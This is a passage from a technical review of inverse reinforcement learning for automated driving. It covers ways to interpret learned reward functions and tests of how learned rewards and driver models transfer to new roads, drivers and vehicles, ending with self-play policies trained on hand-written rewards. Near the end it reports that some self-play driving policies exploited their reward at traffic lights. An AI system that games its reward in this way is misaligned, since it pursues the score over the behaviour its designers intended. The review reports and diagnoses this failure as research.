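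The truck example shows how the sparse version works. The shaped reward was 5 for pulling out, −5 for dropping back and −4 for reaching the front, which adds up to 14 ignoring the signs. If the search can change only the potential of the left lane, the smallest total it can find is 1, which comes from the true reward of 0 for pulling out, 0 for dropping back and 1 for reaching the front.

In grid worlds where Jenner and Gleave had added the shaping themselves, the method recovered rewards close to the originals, but it couldn't do so for rewards that AIRL had learned in those worlds. In a deterministic world, the log of a maximum entropy expert's policy equals the true reward plus shaping, so a perfectly trained AIRL score would have differed from the simple original only by shaping. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learned reward contained errors as well as shaping.

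They also tested the method on mountain car, a toy task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The method made rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories much clearer, although some noise remained.

A simplified reward is easier to read, but it fits the recordings no better than the version it came from. Choosing the neatest of several equivalent simple rewards is a decision about presentation and doesn't show which one the driver had.

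### Comparing two paths from the same state

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward function through pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state. In its example, a car earns 4 for going straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane. This suggests that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, and more pairs could distinguish between the two explanations.

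The method was tested on one AIRL reward, learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a grid world where a player rescues people from a burning building. A search picked informative pairs using six criteria, such as a large difference in reward and a small difference in path. The search took about 15 seconds per pair.

Wehner and colleagues used a small neural network in place of a human reader. After training on 800 pairs, it predicted the rewards of unseen trajectories much better than a network trained on random pairs. But the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues partly attributed this to the reward function, which often gave different values to situations that looked alike. They didn't test the explanations on people, who might learn more or less from them than the network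 did.

None of these three studies tested its tools on road driving. Comparing trajectories would suit the Volkswagen planner well, because it already scores thousands of candidate trajectories from the same starting state in every planning cycle.

The closest driving example is older and simpler. In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) learned a reward in a driving simulation and found that it related intuitively to readings from distance sensors around the car. This check is useful, but it doesn't rule out a wrong reward, because the wrong rule in the grid world also gave sensible values under its training conditions.

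### Writing the reward as code

The alternative is to choose a readable form for the reward before learning starts. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward as a Python program. The model receives expert demonstrations and examples of random behaviour, proposes several programs, and revises them using states that they score badly. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate expert states from the others, as measured by AIRL's discriminator loss.

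In one printed example, an early program gave the full reward of 100 whenever the target object was missing from view, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A comment in the code states this assumption, which a later version of the program removed. Michaud and colleagues needed saliency maps and altered images to find nearly the same mistake in a neural reward function.

The method also works well with little data. On every one of the BabyAI grid-world tasks, it did at least as well with eight demonstrations as GAIL did with 2,000. It did worse than AIRL on a simulated humanoid, scoring about 5,900 at best, while AIRL scored about 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model processes the long lists of numbers describing the humanoid's body poorly.

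Readable code has other drawbacks. Each simulated-robot task needed about 2,000 calls to the language model. A program can fail completely when a small change in the environment breaks one of its assumptions, and code is a poor way to interpret camera images. Some programs also left out part of the task, such as the order in which the agent had to open two doors. The code can also be long, and the reward for setting a timer on a phone runs to more than 200 lines.

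Sapora and colleagues didn't test driving. Positions, speeds and lane markings would be easier for a program to use than camera images, but judging a merge involves many interacting quantities, and a program that handled them all might also be hard to read.

### Named weights in a model of cut-ins

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) uses a small, structured reward. The model predicts whether a driver on a German motorway will cut into a tight gap or stay in lane. It scores each option with a weighted sum of named features covering safety, comfort, efficiency and feasibility. It treats the driver and the vehicle behind the gap as players in a game who usually, but not always, pick the better option. The model's four versions have between 15 and 36 parameters.

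Song interprets the learned weights as drivers' priorities. In the simplest version, safety has a weight of 2.000 in the score for cutting in, and comfort and efficiency each have a weight of 2.000 in the score for staying. But the training procedure limited every weight to between −2 and 2, so the sizes of these three weights mainly reflect that limit, though their signs may be informative.

Training also gave extra importance to cut-ins, which are less common than staying. This deliberately pushed their predicted probabilities above their real frequencies, and the model's weights partly reflect that choice. In three of the four versions, the score for cutting in is the same whether or not the other driver yields, so the other driver's preferences cancel out of the prediction even though the model has named weights for them.

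The most accurate version was right 76.4% of the time, while always predicting "stay" would have been right 78.5% of the time. Song attributes this shortfall to the emphasis on cut-ins. That version's cut-in predictions were right 51% of the time, but it predicted only 24% of the actual cut-ins. Another version predicted 49% of them, and 42% of its cut-in predictions were correct.

These problems are serious but easy to find, because there are only a few parameters and each has a name. Similar artefacts in a large network could go unnoticed.

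### A readable filter before a learned scorer

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from the self-driving company Motional that combines a readable safety rule with a neural network for finer judgements. DriveIRL usually generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, removes those that fail a fixed safety check, and scores the rest with a network of about 88,700 parameters trained by maximum entropy IRL.

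The safety check assumes that the car follows a candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s². The gap must never fall below 1.5 m. Suppose both vehicles start at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the candidate holds that speed. The car covers 15 m in the first second and then about 50 m while braking, a distance that reflects the check's limit on how quickly braking can build up. The vehicle ahead stops after about 32 m, so the starting gap must be at least about 35 m. An engineer can verify this number and argue about whether it's the right one.

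The check protects the car only if its assumptions hold. In an emergency, a car can brake much harder than 3.5 m/s².

The scorer is partly interpretable. It computes a separate score for each of six features, such as time to collision and maximum jerk, and adds them using learned weights. But an attention layer lets each score depend on the other features, so the jerk score doesn't measure jerk alone. Phan-Minh and colleagues also tested a simpler design that kept the features separate, which would be easier to interpret. In simulation, the simpler design had a collision rate of 0.018 and a comfort score of 0.784, compared with 0.001 and 0.840 for the full design.

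They inspected the scorer by removing one feature at a time and retraining it. Removing time to collision raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.055, so the feature matters to the method, but this doesn't show how the original network uses it.

Adding the filter costs less than separating the features. The table gives averages over 3,000 simulated test scenarios, where higher is better for comfort and progress:

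| Planner | Collisions | Tailgating | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 0.986 |
| Scorer with filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 0.971 |

The filter also affects what the scorer learns, because the demonstration is the candidate closest to the human's path, as in the Volkswagen planner. When Phan-Minh and colleagues allowed possibly unsafe candidates to be used as demonstrations, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

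The car then drove on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator on board. Without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it, as in construction zones. It's impressive that a learned reward could handle such heavy traffic, but the drives were far too short to measure how often it fails. The training data also left out lane changes, so the network mainly learned to follow other vehicles.

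The filter lets an engineer see why the planner rejected a candidate, but not why the scorer preferred one of the remaining candidates. The original scorer also made avoidable mistakes. *TreeIRL* (2025), which combines IRL with a tree search, gives examples of simulations in which DriveIRL collided and TreeIRL's planner did not.

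## How learned rewards and driver models fare on new roads, drivers and vehicles

An engineer who can't read a learned reward can still try it out under new conditions. Researchers use four kinds of test, and not all of them involve the reward:

| Test | What changes | Could a behaviour clone take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out recordings | Only the clips; the places stay the same | Yes |
| New places | Road layouts, local rules and habits | Yes |
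| New drivers or vehicles | Preferences, or what the vehicle can do | Yes |
| Re-optimisation | The dynamics or the road, after which researchers train a new policy on the old reward | No |

A behaviour clone has no reward, so a test that can be run on one may measure only the policy. A driver model may do well in a new city because its policy copes with unfamiliar junctions, even if its developers deleted the discriminator after training. Re-optimisation tests the learned reward, because the old policy plays no part in it. Fu and colleagues re-optimised in an altered maze and with a disabled ant, and *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used similar tests for a later method.

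Planners that score candidate trajectories fall in between. They use their reward to choose every path they drive, on any road, but only from the short trajectories that the sampler generates. A good result on a new road is therefore evidence about the reward and the sampler together.

### German traffic models on Chinese and American roads

In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis's group tested driver models in new places. They trained the models on DeepScenario, recorded mostly in Germany, and tested them on INTERACTION, which covers Germany, China and the USA. The table compares these models with ones trained on INTERACTION itself. Each cell lists the result for training on INTERACTION first and DeepScenario second, both averaged over seven training runs.

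| Model | Position error after 10 s (m) | Collisions (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 10.28 → 15.62 | 13.98 → 19.69 | 9.65 → 13.95 |
| Compact network from self-play research, trained with AIRL | 10.12 → 15.22 | 0.57 → 6.47 | 0.30 → 6.89 |
| GraphAIRL, fixed offset | 8.51 → 16.05 | 1.38 → 5.54 | 0.36 → 4.12 |
| GraphAIRL, adaptive offset | 9.05 → 14.44 | 0.70 → 3.24 | 0.30 → 3.89 |
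| New model, small version | 8.78 → 14.26 | 0.40 → 0.81 | 0.32 → 1.49 |
| New model | 8.34 → 12.62 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 1.11 |

The new model's collision rate rose slightly, by less than the variation between training runs, but its position error rose by half. Assuming that every road user keeps a constant velocity gives an error of 17.44 m, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over that simple baseline. GraphAIRL with the fixed offset lost over 80% of its advantage.

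Avoiding other cars therefore seems to carry over better than predicting where people will be in ten seconds, which depends on local speeds and on who goes first at a junction. The survival offset may be part of the reason, because it penalises crashes the same way everywhere.

The group credits the new model's better results to its scene encoding, which gives each road user and each piece of the map its own coordinates. The collision figures support this explanation, since the small version has only 60,000 parameters to GraphAIRL's 146,000 but had a quarter as many collisions as GraphAIRL with the adaptive offset. The position errors support it less well, because the small version's error rose slightly more than GraphAIRL's (5.48 m against 5.39 m). The encoding is also not enough by itself, since the behaviour clone uses it too and crashed in almost 20% of cases.

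The comparison varies more than location. Pedestrians and cyclists make up 44% of the DeepScenario tracks but only 4% of the INTERACTION tracks. The adaptive offset's target was also much lower for DeepScenario than for INTERACTION, so the models trained on DeepScenario had a weaker incentive to avoid crashing. The results combine all three countries, so it is impossible to tell how much worse the models did in China than in Germany.

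The experiment provides little evidence about the learned reward, because the group moved only the policies to the new roads. The group could test the reward by freezing the DeepScenario discriminator and using it to train a new policy on the INTERACTION maps. This training might well fail even if the policies transfer, because successful adversarial training can leave the discriminator with almost no differences to detect between generated and recorded driving.

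### A neural reward meets unfamiliar drivers

A new driver, unlike a new road, may require a different reward. Song, Tan and Wang (2023), in *Towards Efficient Personalized Driver Behavior Modeling with Machine Unlearning*, measured how much less accurate a shared reward is on vehicles it was not fitted to. They used the NGSIM recordings and replaced Huang and colleagues' weighted sum with a neural network.

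The network needs no hand-made features. Each five-second trajectory becomes 50 grids, one for every tenth of a second. Each grid shows which cells of a 300-foot stretch of road are occupied. A recurrent network with convolutional layers processes the grids in order and outputs a single reward value. Song and colleagues generated up to 30 candidate trajectories for each scene, much as Huang and colleagues had, and removed those that ended in a collision or off the road. They trained the network by maximum entropy IRL on 100 vehicles and tested it on 100 others.

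| Reward | Average error on training vehicles (m) | On new vehicles (m) | Increase (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Weighted sum | 2.12 | 2.68 | 0.56 |

The network was much more accurate on both sets, but the move to new vehicles cost the two rewards about the same.

The training error of 0.00 m is a reason for caution. The generated candidates are smooth mathematical curves, which would hardly ever match a real path to the centimetre, so the recorded path must have been one of the options and the network learned to pick it every time. On the road, the driver's future path isn't available as an option. The network may also have learned to recognise recordings instead of good driving, because nearby cars follow their real tracks in the recordings but sometimes brake according to a formula in the simulated scenes.

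To reduce the error on a new driver, Song and colleagues adapt the shared network to that driver's own scenes. They call this *machine unlearning*, which usually means removing the influence of particular training data, although their method removes none. It looks for scenes where the human's trajectory didn't get the highest reward. In those scenes it minimises

−log P(human) + Σ_k log P(wrong_k),

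where the sum covers the K highest-scoring wrong candidates. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term.

Suppose the human's trajectory has probability 0.3, a wrong candidate has 0.5 and a third option has 0.2. If the three rewards could change independently, a fine-tuning step of size 1 would change them by +0.7, −0.5 and −0.2. With K = 1, the unlearning step changes them by +1, −1 and 0, so it corrects only the pair that the network ranked wrongly. The unlearning step also stays the same size as the mistake shrinks, so it matters that the method stops updating on a scene once the human's trajectory scores highest.

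Song and colleagues adapted the network to 150 more vehicles, using 30 scenes from each and testing on another 20:

| Method | Average error (m) |
|---|---|
| Shared network, no adaptation | 0.529 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.466 |
| Unlearning | 0.457 |
| New network for each driver | 0.964 |

Unlearning beat fine-tuning by nine millimetres and ran about 2% faster. Nearly all the improvement comes from using the driver's own data, with either method. That improvement may be overstated, because the 50 scenes from each car must overlap, as they did in Huang and colleagues' study.

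In the last row, a network trained on one driver alone did almost twice as badly as the shared network. Huang and colleagues found instead that personal rewards beat a shared one, but their rewards had only a few weights to fit. A flexible reward apparently has to be trained on many drivers before it is useful for any one of them.

### A linear reward that crashed in its own training scene

Song and colleagues used their reward only to rank a short list of trajectories that were already collision-free. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) used a reward to control the car itself. They rebuilt a linear IRL model that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had designed in an earlier study to help an automated car predict how nearby drivers would respond. The model's four features cover preferred speed,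 lane-keeping, staying on the road and distance from other vehicles.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate set of reward weights to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left in drone recordings of German motorways. The fit failed for 2,302 of them. In 97% of the failures, the fitting process pushed the weights strongly towards rewarding drivers for missing their preferred speed, much as in the earlier example of the driver behind the truck, who appeared to prefer delay.

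The remaining 3,279 simulated drivers started from the same positions as the humans they were modelled on. They also had perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go. All the humans had changed lanes safely, but the simulated drivers behaved as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of simulated drivers |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle in front | 18.1% |
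| Left the road | 15.0% |

The model reproduced only 24% of the lane changes if failed fits also count as failures. Those it reproduced were riskier than the originals. When crossing into the new lane, the simulated cars were on average 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for people, and were closing on it much faster.

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to how the reward weights are fitted to lane changes. Suppose a driver behind a slow truck pulls into a busy left lane. The collision feature depends only on distance, so it penalizes the new position even if all the cars there are moving at the same speed. The fit can account for the driver's choice only by giving the collision feature a low weight. But moving left still lowers the reward a little, so the simulated driver stays behind the truck, and the collision penalty is then too weak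 to keep it from hitting the truck. With hand-picked weights, the same poor feature would mainly have affected when the driver changed lanes.

The model also planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, or about six metres at motorway speed. Overtaking a truck brings no benefit within six metres.

The road, driver and vehicle stayed the same in this experiment, so it doesn't test transfer to new conditions. But it shows that a reward can fail as soon as a simulated driver acts on it, even when the reward is a readable weighted sum of four features rather than a neural network. Siebinga and colleagues suggest using time to collision instead of distance, and better features might fix much of the problem. More recordings probably wouldn't, because they would only adjust the weights on the same features.

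Siebinga and colleagues also warn against judging a driver model by its average distance from the human's path, because a car can stay close to that path and still hit its neighbour. They recommend checking first whether the model makes the same manoeuvre as the human, and then whether it keeps similar safety margins.

### Keeping the reward when the dynamics change

A driver's old reward may still be right when a change in the vehicle or road surface makes the old policy wrong. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a traffic model around this idea in *Objective-aware Traffic Simulation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Bad weather, for example, changes how quickly cars can accelerate and brake. Developers of an ordinary traffic simulator would have to record traffic in those conditions and recalibrate their formulas. Zheng and colleagues instead keep the learned reward and use it to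 train a new policy under the changed dynamics, without new recordings.

Their model uses Fu and colleagues' two-part discriminator with a state-only reward, and all vehicles share one policy. They first tested how well it imitated recorded traffic in Hangzhou and Los Angeles under unchanged conditions. At one Hangzhou junction the position error was 10.7 m, compared with 129.0 m for the better of two calibrated car-following formulas. On the Los Angeles recordings it was 681.5 m, compared with 1,280.9 m. An error that large suggests that the model did not capture traffic there very well.

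The model also imitated better than a multi-agent version of GAIL. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the invariant reward helps, but imitation in an unchanged environment can't show that a reward is invariant.

Re-optimisation is the more relevant experiment, and Zheng and colleagues report that their model was more robust to changed dynamics than the methods they compared it with. This is direct evidence that a learned driving reward can be reused. However, they scored the reward's transfer with a hand-crafted reward function, so a high score means that the retrained traffic drove well by the researchers' own definition. Testing whether real drivers would behave that way in the rain would require comparing the retrained policy with recordings made in the rain.

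Such recordings would also test the method's assumption that a driver's objective stays constant while the dynamics vary. People may leave longer gaps on a wet road because the same reward favours longer gaps when braking takes longer. They may also become more anxious and weigh risk more heavily, in which case the old reward would be wrong.

### Ten demonstrations of an aggressive driver

The reward should usually change with the driver, so a useful method has to relearn it quickly. *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (Wang, Li and Chan, 2021), a follow-up to the work on augmented AIRL, combines AIRL with *meta-learning*, a way of finding starting parameters that can adapt to a new task after little training. The task is again a lane change on a simulated highway, demonstrated by computer programs.

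In each round, the method trains a separate copy of the shared discriminator and policy on each driving style, then moves the shared parameters part of the way towards the average of the trained copies. Suppose a discriminator parameter starts at 1, and training takes it to 2 for conservative driving and 4 for neutral driving. The average is 3. Wang, Li and Chan use a rate of 0.5 for the discriminator, so the parameter moves halfway from 1 to 3 and starts the next round at 2.

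The model was trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to an aggressive style with 5 to 50 demonstrations. About ten were enough to bring the success rate close to 100%. The table shows how far the distributions of speed and acceleration differed from the aggressive expert's (lower is better).

| Quantity | Meta-learned AIRL | Ordinary pretraining, then fine-tuning | AIRL from scratch |
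|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The aggressive style was more extreme than either training style, so the model couldn't have matched it by averaging the two. But training on the new demonstrations changed both the reward and the policy, and the highway stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that the reward and policy can adapt quickly together, not that a learned reward works under new conditions without further training. Wang, Li and Chan also didn't test a meta-learned policy with a new discriminator, which would have shown how much the old reward contributed to the fast adaptation.

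### Self-play with a hand-set reward

All these methods start from recordings of driving. In *self-play*, by contrast, many copies of one policy drive among each other in simulation, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning from a hand-written reward. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for 1.6 billion km in the Gigaflow simulator without any human driving data. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

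The reward has positive terms for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalties for running red lights and stop signs and for harsh acceleration and jerk. Each simulated driver gets random weights on these terms, and the policy receives the weights as an input, along with the vehicle's size and handling. An engineer can therefore change the driving style or the vehicle without retraining. For example, the policy runs more red lights when the penalty for them has a lower weight, and it makes a U-turn with a compact car where it makes a three-point turn with a larger vehicle.

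Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained one policy on eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road, which they randomly stretched and reflected. They then tested it on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. It beat the previous best result on all three, although the earlier systems were each built for a single benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The team examined every collision and judged the policy to be at fault in only five, all in Waymax.

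This is stronger evidence of good driving in new places than the adversarial driver models' results on INTERACTION. It also shows that a car can drive competently in simulation without a reward inferred from people.

The three benchmarks define good driving in ways that sometimes conflict. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and rewards progress. A policy must be competent to do well on both, but it could do so without driving like a person.

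The best evidence of human likeness comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a separate test that compares simulated road users with recorded ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy scored 0.62 on the challenge's combined realism measure, ahead of several models trained on recordings. Some human habits evidently follow from the goal of arriving without crashing, and a policy can learn those by itself. But the result doesn't show that the policy matches the best models trained on recordings, and a combined score can hide the absence of a particular habit.

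The safety figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents comes from a simulation in which every driver used the same policy with its weights set for safety. It therefore doesn't measure how well the policy would drive among human drivers.

Later work on self-play treats human-like driving as an open problem. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that maximises its reward may be unpredictable to the people around it. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which adapts a policy to a city by self-play on that city's map, also calls human-like behaviour a key challenge.

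A hand-set reward can also leave something out. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on the map of a real city where they hope to use them. These policies did worse than Gigaflow's on CARLA and Waymax. The researchers traced the gap to specific failures, including policies that exploited the reward at traffic lights and a reward that gave no incentive to stop at stop signs. Because the reward had named terms, they could identify what was missing once they noticed a problem.

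Researchers have started to combine ideas from self-play and adversarial IRL. *SPACeR* uses self-play with an added reward for behaving like a model trained on human driving, while Konstantinidis's group adds a survival bonus to a reward for resembling human driving. In both cases, the researchers have to choose how much weight to give human likeness.
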